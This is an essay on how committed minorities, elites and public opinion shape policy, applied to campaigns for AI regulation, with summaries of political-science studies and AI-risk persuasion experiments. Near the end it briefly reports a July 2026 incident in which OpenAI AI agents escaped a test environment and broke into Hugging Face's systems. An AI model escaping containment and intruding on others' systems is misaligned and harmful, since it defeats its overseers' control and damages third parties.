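The claim that average citizens have almost no influence is now in doubt. When Enns treated the public as one group, he found that policy reflected its preferences even after he accounted for business and membership organisations. He also cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington, who used voting records instead of surveys. They compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and found no sign that poorer areas were less well represented.

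The better-off may still have somewhat more influence than everyone else, in the United States and elsewhere. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* reviews published research in which this gap is smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies. That would be surprising if the unusually large sums spent on American elections were the main cause of such gaps.

Gilens and Page's finding on interest groups has held up better, and the coefficient for interest groups barely changes when the model includes average citizens and economic elites. Bashir points out that a membership organisation such as the National Rifle Association had roughly as much influence as a single business group, and that business had more influence overall because the study included more business groups. A committed minority can therefore gain influence by organising.

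Nobody in this dispute has measured the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such a family has little in common with the investors and executives behind the super PAC network Leading the Future. Gelman and Enns both expect political influence to rise steeply near the top of the income scale, but neither has tested this.

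### How often majorities get their way

Gilens's data also give a rough idea of how much a large majority helps. Bashir reports that the government made a change within four years 47% of the time when at least 80% of average citizens favoured it, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of elites did. Only 33% of all the proposals succeeded, so strong public support was an advantage, but slightly more than half of the proposals that had it still failed.

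Those odds may overstate public opinion's influence, because pollsters tend to ask about proposals already in the news. The sociologist Paul Burstein avoided this problem by choosing policy proposals at random, and his results support the view that opinion does not influence policy on every issue. An AI bill about audit standards is more like one of Burstein's proposals than like a famous dispute over taxes or abortion. Gallup found 80% support for AI safety rules in general, which is not the same as 80% support for a specific proposal in Gilens's data.

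In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each US state, in areas including abortion, health care and education. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often when an issue was salient and when the majority was large, though many large majorities still didn't get the policy they wanted.

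Lax and Phillips also found that states were highly responsive to opinion. Policy can respond to opinion and still go against the majority. Suppose that support for a policy ranges from 52% to 80% across states, and that states adopt it only where support passes 70%. States with more support are then much more likely to have the policy, but those between 52% and 70% lack it even though most of their residents want it. In such cases, a campaign that raised support from 55% to 60% would not get the policy adopted, but one that raised it from 68% to 73% would.

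### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains why public attention makes such a difference. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. These rules affect jobs and the control of large firms, but voters rarely think about them. Politicians had little to gain from learning the subject, so they deferred to the managers of big companies, who knew it best. Managers supplied the expertise, sat on the committees that drafted the rules and usually got what they wanted.

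Once voters care about an issue, a party can win votes by opposing business, journalists stop relying on company experts, and legislators have a reason to find advice elsewhere. Lobbyists still know more than most legislators, but their knowledge gives them less influence. Culpepper thinks managers owe their power mainly to expertise and deference, and less to campaign donations.

If this holds for AI, companies should get their way most often on technical matters, such as which models a law covers, what an outside auditor may inspect and how soon a developer must report an incident, and less often on subjects that voters follow, such as data centres or children's use of chatbots. A single bill can contain both kinds of question. Voters may notice whether Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, but few will notice whether its final text preserves stricter state laws. Public pressure could therefore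 get a law passed while companies shape its most important clause.

The theory also bears on the disagreement between insiders and movement builders. Advisers who brief officials in private work where companies have their greatest advantage, so they need expertise and access as good as the companies'. Leicht's warning that public attention leads to badly drafted law may also be right. Campaigners could then have to choose between a precise law that industry has shaped and a cruder one that industry opposes.

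The quiet politics account would look wrong if AI companies repeatedly won prominent fights against a clear majority, or if safety groups regularly beat a united industry on rules the public had never heard of. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is only weak evidence for the account, because veto points favoured the moratorium's opponents. A better test would be the passage of a new federal law that the largest AI companies jointly opposed. The passage of a law that some of them supported would show little about whether voters can defeat organised business.

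Attention may also do less harm to companies whose products people like. In later work with Kathleen Thelen, Culpepper argued that firms such as Amazon can draw on their customers' loyalty when governments try to regulate them. AI companies may have a similar defence, since heavy users of AI think better of it than non-users do. A bill restricting a popular chatbot could therefore divide the public in a way that limits on data centres would not.

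## How can a small committed group beat a larger indifferent one?

A small group can defeat a much larger one when its members have more at stake and politicians expect them to remember the issue at the next election. The economist Mancur Olson explained why such groups organise more easily than large ones. The political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether the smaller group ought to win.

### Why large groups struggle to organise

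In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson started from the fact that a law benefits everyone it covers, including people who did nothing to get it passed. A self-interested person will therefore help only if

increase in the chance of success × personal benefit > personal cost

Suppose a rule would be worth $20 to each of 100 million people and would cost each of four companies $200 million. The public would gain $2 billion in total, and the companies would lose $800 million. But a person whose $10 donation raises the rule's chances by one in ten million can expect to gain only 0.0002 cents from it, while a company that spends $10 million to cut the rule's chances by ten percentage points can expect to save $20 million. The companies will therefore pay for a campaign and the public won't, even if every member of the public wants the rule.

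Olson thought large groups survive mainly by offering members something outsiders can't have. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known American gun-rights group, sends its members a magazine and runs training courses. A hunter who joins for the magazine also helps pay for its lobbying.

Yet many people give time and money to causes that offer them nothing in return. One explanation is that they count other people's benefits as well as their own. For a donor who cares equally about all 100 million people, the one-in-ten-million chance of producing $2 billion in total benefits gives the $10 donation an expected value of $200. Olson's argument applies much less to such people, who are common in movements with strong moral aims.

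Applied to AI, the theory predicts that companies will organise before the public does, and that the first citizens to organise will be unusually altruistic or personally affected. It is better at predicting how hard each side will try than which side will win, because the better-funded side can still lose.

### Should the more intense side win?

Dahl discussed the question of fairness in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Suppose a town of 100 people votes on whether to hold a late-night market in one street. Sixty people would quite like a market, and the 40 who live in the street would lose sleep. If everyone votes on that question alone, the market wins 60 to 40, although the losers care far more than the winners do.

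Dahl doubted that constitutional rules could solve the problem. The US Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, whether or not they feel strongly about an issue. No one can directly see how much another person cares, and a rule that favoured intense feeling would reward people for exaggerating.

Elections may favour intense voters without any special rule. In *Frustrated Majorities*, Hill (2022) argues that explanations such as special interests and voters' own failures don't fully account for why majorities fail to get their way. Its chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition* builds a mathematical model on six assumptions that rule out those explanations. In the model, differences in intensity and competition for votes are enough to make candidates side with a minority.

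Candidates can be surer of winning the votes of people who care intensely about an issue. Suppose 70 voters mildly favour a policy and 30 strongly oppose it. Supporting the policy might make each of the 70 supporters one percentage point more likely to vote for the candidate, which is worth 0.7 votes on average. Opposing it might make each of the 30 opponents 40 points more likely to vote for the candidate, which is worth 12 votes on average. A candidate who only wants to win will therefore oppose the policy.

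Candidates still have to find out which voters care. Hill argues that voters reveal their intensity by making sacrifices to take part in politics, such as spending a Saturday at a legislator's public meeting. The signal is imperfect, because giving up a Saturday is easier for a retired person than for a parent with two jobs.

Hill thinks politicians who frustrate majorities in this way may be representing their constituents well. In a review of the book, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) accepted that candidates can have good electoral reasons to court committed minorities, but guessed that most readers would not fully accept Hill's conclusions. They doubt whether the result is good for democracy, but a campaigner can use the theory without settling that question.

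In *Tyranny of the Minority*, Bishin traces intensity partly to social identity. People who see an issue as part of who they are learn more about it and take part more in politics, and candidates respond to them. Gun owners already meet at gun shops, in clubs and on hunting trips. Americans who worry about AI have few such ties, though illustrators or translators who fear for their work may come to see AI as an issue for their profession.

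### The gun-control case

On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About 90% of Americans then supported expanded background checks for gun buyers, but the proposal failed in the Senate the following April. In *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation is the victory of an intense minority*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013) argued that voters have only one vote to judge a politician on many issues, and that most supporters of background checks based theirs on something else. Lack of public attention can't explain the result, since few Senate votes that year were more prominent.

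The Senate offers a way to test the argument. Senators serve six-year terms and about a third of them face re-election every two years, so in any vote on a gun bill, some senators are closer to an election than others. *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2014) compared these senators with one another and also compared individual senators' votes at different points in their terms. In both comparisons, senators were more likely to vote with the gun lobby when they were closer to an election.

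Only Democrats changed their votes in this way. In the researchers' model, a politician has personal views but also wants to keep the job. A Democrat who favours gun control can vote for it early in a term and against it as the election nears. Most Republicans opposed gun control anyway, so an approaching election gave them no reason to switch.

The effect also appeared only in states where the group of committed pro-gun voters was of intermediate size, large enough to decide a close election but small enough for a senator to neglect early in the term. A senator can ignore a tiny group throughout the term, but can't risk voting against a very large one even in the first year.

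A later version of the study, *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018), tested two more issues. On the environment, Republican senators moved towards regulation as an election approached, so a committed minority can also push politicians to support new rules. On abortion, an approaching election made no difference. The researchers attribute this to abortion having single-issue voters on both sides, so a senator who changes position gains some and loses others. On guns and the environment, retiring senators did not change their votes, which is good evidence that the others were thinking about re-election. The team published the study in a journal as *The Tyranny of the Single-Minded* (2021).

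If AI safety gained issue voters while opponents of regulation had only money, senators might behave as they did on the environment. If both sides had committed voters, the abortion result suggests senators would follow their own preferences, and private briefings might matter more than public pressure.

Still, vote-switching alone does not explain why background checks failed. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, six short of the 60 votes the measure needed. Four Democrats opposed it on the merits, and their leader, Harry Reid, voted no for procedural reasons. If all five had voted yes, the measure would still have failed, with 59 votes. Three of the four were up for election in 2014, as the theory predicts, but the fourth, Heidi Heitkamp, had just begun a six-year term. The measure's opponents needed their committed voters, a party that mostly agreed with them, and the 60-vote rule.

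A committed minority cannot block everything. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the Senate passed a more modest gun law by 65 votes to 33. Fifteen Republicans voted for it, and only two of them were running for re-election that year.

### Counting issue voters

A small example shows when it helps to win over more people and when it helps to make existing supporters care more. Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 500 favour a rule, 200 oppose it and 300 are undecided. Opponents expect to lose more, so 10% of them (20 people) are issue voters, compared with 2% of supporters (10 people). If everyone else decides on other grounds, a candidate considering the rule compares only these two groups of issue voters.

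| Change from the starting position | Issue voters for the rule | Issue voters against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% of 500 = 10 | 10% of 200 = 20 |
| All 300 undecided people become supporters | 2% of 800 = 16 | 20 |
| Instead, 11 existing supporters become issue voters | 10 + 11 = 21 | 20 |
| Instead, opponents' intensity falls to 5% | 10 | 5% of 200 = 10 |
| Opponents' intensity falls to 5% and 50 undecided people become supporters | 2% of 550 = 11 | 10 |

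At the start, a candidate who backs the rule wins 10 issue voters and loses 20. Persuading every undecided person raises support from 50% to 80%, but the candidate still wins only 16 issue voters and loses 20. If a campaign instead makes 11 existing supporters care enough to vote on the issue, the candidate wins 21 and loses 20, even though support in the polls stays the same.

In this example, persuading 50 undecided people produces one new issue voter, the same result as turning one existing supporter into an issue voter. Persuasion is the better use of money only if it costs less than a fiftieth as much per person. That may be possible, since a popular video can reach millions of people cheaply, while an organiser may spend weeks getting one person to campaign.

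The 2% rate is the weakest assumption. People newly persuaded by a video may care less than long-standing supporters, in which case even 16 issue voters would be an overestimate. But the example treats persuasion and intensity as separate, and an argument frightening enough to change someone's mind might also make the issue a priority for them.

A larger pool of supporters also makes recruitment easier. To reach 21 issue voters, a campaign must motivate 4.2% of 500 supporters but only 2.6% of 800. Persuading people first and organising them later could therefore make sense, if the campaign has time for both.

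Calming the opposition can help as much as either strategy. When opponents' intensity falls from 10% to 5%, they lose ten issue voters, as many as a campaign would gain by persuading 500 undecided people. Each side then has ten issue voters, so the campaign can take the lead by winning over 50 undecided people. A legislator might calm opponents by exempting the people who fear a rule most. For instance, an AI bill that covers only the largest developers gives the owner of a small software firm less reason to fight it.

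The comparison also leaves out party loyalty and how close the race is. A committed voter who would never support the other party is no threat to a candidate, and a candidate who leads by 200 votes can ignore both groups. Advocates therefore gain most from issue voters in closely contested districts who are willing to switch parties or vote in a primary.

### Why a referendum is different

In a referendum, people vote on a single issue, and a voter who cares a little counts as much as one who cares a great deal. Intensity matters only because committed people are more likely to turn out, give money and persuade their neighbours.

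Suppose the same 1,000 people vote on the rule directly. If 30% of supporters and 80% of opponents turn out, the rule has 150 votes for and 160 against. If 30% of the undecided also vote, they add 90 votes, and the rule passes if at least 51 of them support it. The undecided, who were almost no use to the campaign when a candidate was counting issue voters, now decide the result. The same would be true of a ballot measure on AI.

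Polls can greatly overstate the support a measure will get in a referendum. National polls put support for background checks at 90%, but Washington State's voters approved them in 2014 with about 59% of the vote. In 2016 Nevada's voters approved a similar measure with just over 50%, and Maine's rejected one, with about 48% in favour. These are only three states, and each measure had its own wording, but all three results fell well short of the national polls. Some people who say yes to a pollster evidently don't vote, or change their minds once they hear the other side. Still, background checks passed in two of the three states after failing in Congress.

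### The 3.5% rule

Activists often hope that a fixed share of the population will be enough to win. The best-known figure is 3.5%. In a 2013 talk, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth said that no government had survived once 3.5% of the population had mobilised against it at a peak event. In the United States that would be about 11 million protesters, according to Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025). The "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 drew nearly 7 million people, or about 2% of the population.

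The figure comes from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan assembled on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to Commons Library, an online archive for activists, every campaign sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and had a clear effect on the outcome. Chenoweth measured participation by the number of people at the largest single event, not total attendance over the whole campaign.

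A crowd of that size can bring down a government by disrupting the economy and dividing the people who keep the government in power. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and officials may change sides when they think the government is finished. A US senator considering an AI bill faces nothing similar. The senator can wait for the next election, and the protesters may not live in the senator's state.

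Harvard Kennedy School's *3.5% rule* explains that when 3.5% of a population takes an active part in a protest movement, a high proportion of the population probably sympathises with them. So the rule gives little support to the idea that 3.5% can win while everyone else is indifferent. It fits equally well with the view that campaigners must persuade the public before a large protest is possible.

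Chenoweth has warned against treating the figure as a target. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) calls it a description of past movements and says reaching it without building wider public support does not guarantee success. A movement in Bahrain appears to have failed decisively between 2011 and 2014, although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

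Chenoweth also cautions activists who set out to reach the number. The movements in the data did not know about the rule, and most organised before digital tools made it easy to gather a crowd. They needed years of training and local organisation to bring out so many people, and that work may have contributed as much to their success as the size of the crowd. An AI group that filled the streets through a viral post would not have that organisation behind it.

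Protest may also have become less effective since the period the data cover. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026), a study of democratic transitions, cites Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 34% of the time after 2010, down from more than 65% in the 1990s.

### The 10% model

Another popular claim is that an idea takes over once 10% of people hold it firmly. It comes from a computer model and not from a study of real campaigns. In the model that Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, describe, each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At the start everyone holds B except for a committed minority, who hold A and never change. At each step:

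1. The computer picks a speaker at random and then picks a listener.
2. The speaker states an opinion. A speaker who holds both chooses one at random.
3. If the listener does not already hold that opinion, the listener adds it.
4. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other opinion. The committed minority never change, whatever they hear.

Suppose Ben holds opinion B and a committed neighbour tells him A. He now holds both. If he hears A again next, he drops B, but if he hears B, he drops A. While most people hold B, he will usually hear B next, so most people who hold both opinions return to the majority.

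Xie and colleagues turn these rules into equations. The share of people who hold only B changes at the rate

n<sub>AB</sub><sup>2</sup> + n<sub>AB</sub>n<sub>B</sub> − n<sub>A</sub>n<sub>B</sub> − pn<sub>B</sub>

where *p* is the committed share, and n<sub>A</sub>, n<sub>B</sub> and n<sub>AB</sub> are the shares of uncommitted people who hold A, B or both. The last term represents committed people giving B-holders doubts, and n<sub>AB</sub>n<sub>B</sub> represents the majority winning doubters back.

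When 5% of the population is committed to A, the equations settle at a point where about 89% still hold only B, nearly 6% hold both and fewer than 1% have converted to A. Even when the committed share is just below the threshold of about 9.8%, 65% still hold only B. Once the share reaches the threshold, converts become common enough to meet and reinforce one another, and everyone who still held only B switches to A.

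The size of the minority also determines how long the switch takes. If the minority is above the threshold, a population of a million takes only about twice as long to switch as a population of a thousand. If it is below the threshold, the time grows exponentially with population size, so a country would in effect never switch.

The 10% figure depends on assumptions that don't hold in politics. Nobody is committed to B, so the minority has no determined opponents. People lose nothing by changing their minds, and in the main version anyone can talk to anyone. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) relaxed some of these assumptions. When the committed people were also the most talkative, they needed about a tenth as many members as a randomly chosen minority. When the population had partisan divisions, it was harder for the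 minority to win. The threshold is not a useful target for a campaign, because changing one assumption can shrink it to a tenth of its size.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the American civil-rights movement fits their result, because it began soon after Black Americans passed 10% of the population. But Black Americans made up about 19% of the population in 1790, when most were enslaved. A group's share of the population also differs from the share of people committed to a cause.

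### The 25% experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested a similar idea on real people. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched, lost money if they didn't, and then moved on to new partners. Every group soon agreed on a name.

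The researchers then planted people who always used a different name. In the five groups where these people made up less than a quarter of the total, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, where they made up between 25% and 31%, the new name spread to most of each group. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted person made the difference between failure and success.

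Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person remembers the last dozen or so rounds and picks the name that has worked best. A person who remembers 12 rounds will switch after meeting the new name in at least seven of them. If partners are assigned at random, the chance of that is about 0.4% when the minority is 20% of the group and about 1.4% when it is 25%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, so a small increase in the minority's size can start a cascade.

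The researchers point out that their result contradicts the 10% models. They also say that 25% is not a universal figure, and that people with shorter memories would switch more easily. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name to another except to match their partners. By contrast, a chip company does not drop its objections to export controls just because a quarter of the people it deals with support them.

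The experiment may be better evidence about informal habits than about law. If enough engineers at an AI company insisted on a certain safety check before each release, others might adopt it to work smoothly with them, and no legislator would have to vote for the change.

### When uninformed individuals help the majority

Unlike these studies, an experiment with fish suggests that indifferent individuals can limit a committed minority's power. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) first used a computer model in which six individuals wanted to go to one target and five to another. When the five had a much stronger preference, they usually led the whole group. Adding individuals with no preference returned control to the six, because the newcomers copied whichever direction seemed most common around them.

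The team then repeated the test with golden shiners, which swim in tight schools. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to a yellow one, which shiners naturally prefer. The five usually won when there were no untrained fish, but the blue majority won more often when the team added five or ten. When the majority had the stronger preference, untrained fish made no clear difference.

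Princeton University's *Less knowledge, more power* (2011) overstated the evidence when it presented this result as a challenge to the idea that an outspoken minority can manipulate uncommitted voters. The effect weakened when there were very many uninformed individuals, because their random movements drowned out everyone's preferences. In some versions of the model, the minority won however many uninformed individuals were present. The fish could also see which way most of their neighbours were going, while undecided voters may see mainly the side that buys more advertising.

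The models of Couzin and Xie are compatible because they give the undecided different roles. In Xie's model, the committed minority faces no organised opposition and wins by repetition. In Couzin's, it faces a slightly larger group with its own view, and the uninformed add to that group's influence. For AI, the fish experiment suggests that undecided people could strengthen a majority if they could see what it wanted, for example through published polls or local groups' endorsements. But they would have to take part in the decision. If they never write to a legislator, the committed can still dominate the legislator's inbox.

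### Why there is no threshold for passing a law

Chenoweth counted governments that fell, Xie and colleagues counted simulated opinions, Centola and colleagues counted the names people chose for a face, and Couzin and colleagues recorded which way a school of fish swam. None of these studies measured whether a legislature passed a bill, which must get past several veto points while its opponents organise against it. To find a threshold for legislation, researchers would have to compare many bills, count the committed people on each side, and allow for money, party control and the number of veto points. Bouton and colleagues come closest because they studied real Senate votes. They found that a minority's influence depends on the state and on whether the minority has committed opponents.

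In the gun case, a single percentage would have been a poor predictor of the outcome. In 2013 the NRA claimed about five million members, or 1.6% of the population, which is below all the well-known thresholds. Supporters of background checks had 90% of the public with them, but the NRA's side won because it only had to block a bill.

In the example of 1,000 voters, the supporters won with 21 issue voters, or 2.1% of the electorate. That isn't a threshold either, because if their opponents had 50 issue voters, the supporters would need 51.

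## Can undecided people be persuaded about AI risk, and do they then act?

People who read or hear about an AI catastrophe often rate the danger higher when researchers ask them immediately afterwards. There is much less evidence that the change lasts, that AI then matters more to them than other issues, or that they do anything about it.

### What election campaigns have learned

To test persuasion in the field, researchers randomly choose voters to receive a visit, phone call or leaflet, then compare their views with those of similar people the campaign didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments from US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which provided ten times as much statistical evidence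 on personal contact as earlier studies had, and again found an average effect of zero.

There were two exceptions. Campaigns sometimes won votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day could also change minds, but the effect showed up only when researchers measured it immediately, and it tended to fade.

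A poll is not enough to identify persuadable voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters responded to a conversation, then concentrated on similar people. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, past experience and intuition. A campaign on AI might therefore do badly if it visited everyone who had told a pollster they were "not sure".

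How fast an effect fades seems to depend on the kind of contact. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues studied a Texas governor's race in which the campaign let them randomise when its adverts ran (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The adverts raised the governor's support at once, but most of the gain had gone about a week later. Broockman and Kalla studied ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami, in which canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different (*Durably Reducing Transphobia*, 2016). The voters' attitudes to transgender people improved, and the improvement lasted at least three months.

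### Is AI an easier subject?

In a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides. Kalla and Broockman found clearer persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels are little help to voters. AI looks more like a ballot measure, since neither party has won most people's trust on it and many people have heard few arguments about it. Their opinions of AI should therefore be easier to change than their votes in a general election.

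That advantage shrinks if the aim is to change votes. A Republican who comes to fear AI will still see each candidate's party on the ballot, and may vote by it. Opinions may also be settling. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that the public "has already made up its mind on AI" and wants more active regulation, but the consultancy Teneo called Britain "still persuadable". Both could be right if most people have decided they want rules but not how much the rules matter to them.

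### What headlines change

The largest experiments on AI risk tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three experiments, run online in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. People in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were all about present harms, and the third's were all good news about AI. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

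The existential-risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point and the rest not changing their rating. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance.

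Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false and they tested each at the usual 5% level, three or four would still look true by chance. They therefore adjusted for the number of tests, and the five-point results remained statistically significant.

Reading about existential risk mostly did not reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third experiment. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

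These results apply to individual readers, who can report worrying about two things in the same survey. Warnings about extinction could still crowd out other subjects in a legislature that has time for only one AI bill.

### A lecture and a three-minute text

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded.

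Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one band. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times.

The people who knew least about the subject shifted their estimates the most. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This fits the view, common among advocates of broad persuasion, that newcomers are the easiest to convince, but the finding depends on nine people in a lecture hall.

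There was no control group, and an audience that has just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Attendees had also chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them already thought that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. Soares had an interest in the result too, because he co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk.

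In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested four short explanations of AI risk on 100 Americans, 80 from an online panel and 20 who were friends and family. Each person read one explanation and spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Of the respondents, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the texts could easily have been due to chance.

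Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their minds, instead of measuring their views before and after. Friends and paid strangers may both find it hard to answer "no change", and without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the 79% reflects politeness. Wilson also wants a mass movement on AI and presents the result as a reason to build one.

### Why some people reject extinction risk

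In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it then put the statement to a new sample, 31% of whom disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers.

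| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Climate change, war and pandemics are more pressing |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | Some still feared other harms, such as governments using AI against their own people |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% | AI does only what people program it to do |
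| AI has benefits | 9% | People should embrace the technology |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | Computers have no consciousness or emotions |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% | People have watched too many films |

Several of these objections are claims about what AI can do, so new evidence could change people's minds. Someone who pointed to Siri's mistakes in 2023 may think differently after using a more recent system. Better evidence of danger may not weaken the most common objection at all, because a person can accept that AI is dangerous and still want the government to deal with climate change first. Among younger people who disagreed, 43% gave this reason, compared with 28% of older ones.

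The wording of the statement probably encouraged disagreement. Many respondents objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war, and Rethink Priorities points out that they might still support action on AI. A campaign could drop the comparison without weakening its main argument.

### A real incident, expert warnings and the industry's case

A visible failure can counter the belief that the danger is imaginary. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held shortly before and after the details became widely known. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

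The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard. Many participants were horrified, and Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

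The comparison is suggestive but weak. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, for instance by adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and the news had changed between the rounds. Engagious doesn't give sample sizes, name a sponsor or say whether the same people came back in August. If they did, the result would count against the claim that a failed first attempt at persuasion makes a second one harder.

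In both rounds, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". The script included six, among them government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch a system off in a crisis. In the July round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may therefore support these rules without being persuaded that AI could cause extinction, although persuading them might still affect how much they care.

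Warnings from company chiefs are different from messages that scientists agree, which climate change campaigners have often used. The theory is that learning what scientists think changes a person's own beliefs, which then increases support for action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied this theory to AI in two preregistered experiments. The messages increased support for socially beneficial AI, but the result may not apply to warnings about risk.

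A consensus message about extinction would also be harder to write honestly. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave far higher numbers than most. A message could accurately say that many experts take the risk seriously, but not that experts agree. In Wilson's small test, the text about expert concern did no better than the other three.

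There are fewer tests of pro-industry messages. Engagious played its groups an optimistic script about AI's benefits, and participants doubted its claims that AI would lengthen lives, produce more food and strengthen the economy. They also did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. But Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules, and a firm working for AI companies might have written a stronger script, perhaps with more emphasis on China. Some conservative men in the groups worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

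### Which dangers make people want to act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, compared 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal overall but did well with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An organization worried about catastrophic misuse of AI could therefore reach some voters by talking about these weapons instead of extinction.

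The test ranks themes against each other, so one has to come last even if every message works, and the ranking can't show whether reading about extinction makes people more likely to act than reading nothing. Participants also had to say what would move them, and they can be wrong about that. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

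Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor score for extinction partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, and partly to the difficulty of imagining something outside their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign agency and a policy institute, and they recommend the kind of campaign that their results favour.

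The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a preregistered trial in March 2026, it gave 3,467 British adults material about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. The lab put the harms on an index.

| AI harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
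| Human extinction | 14 |

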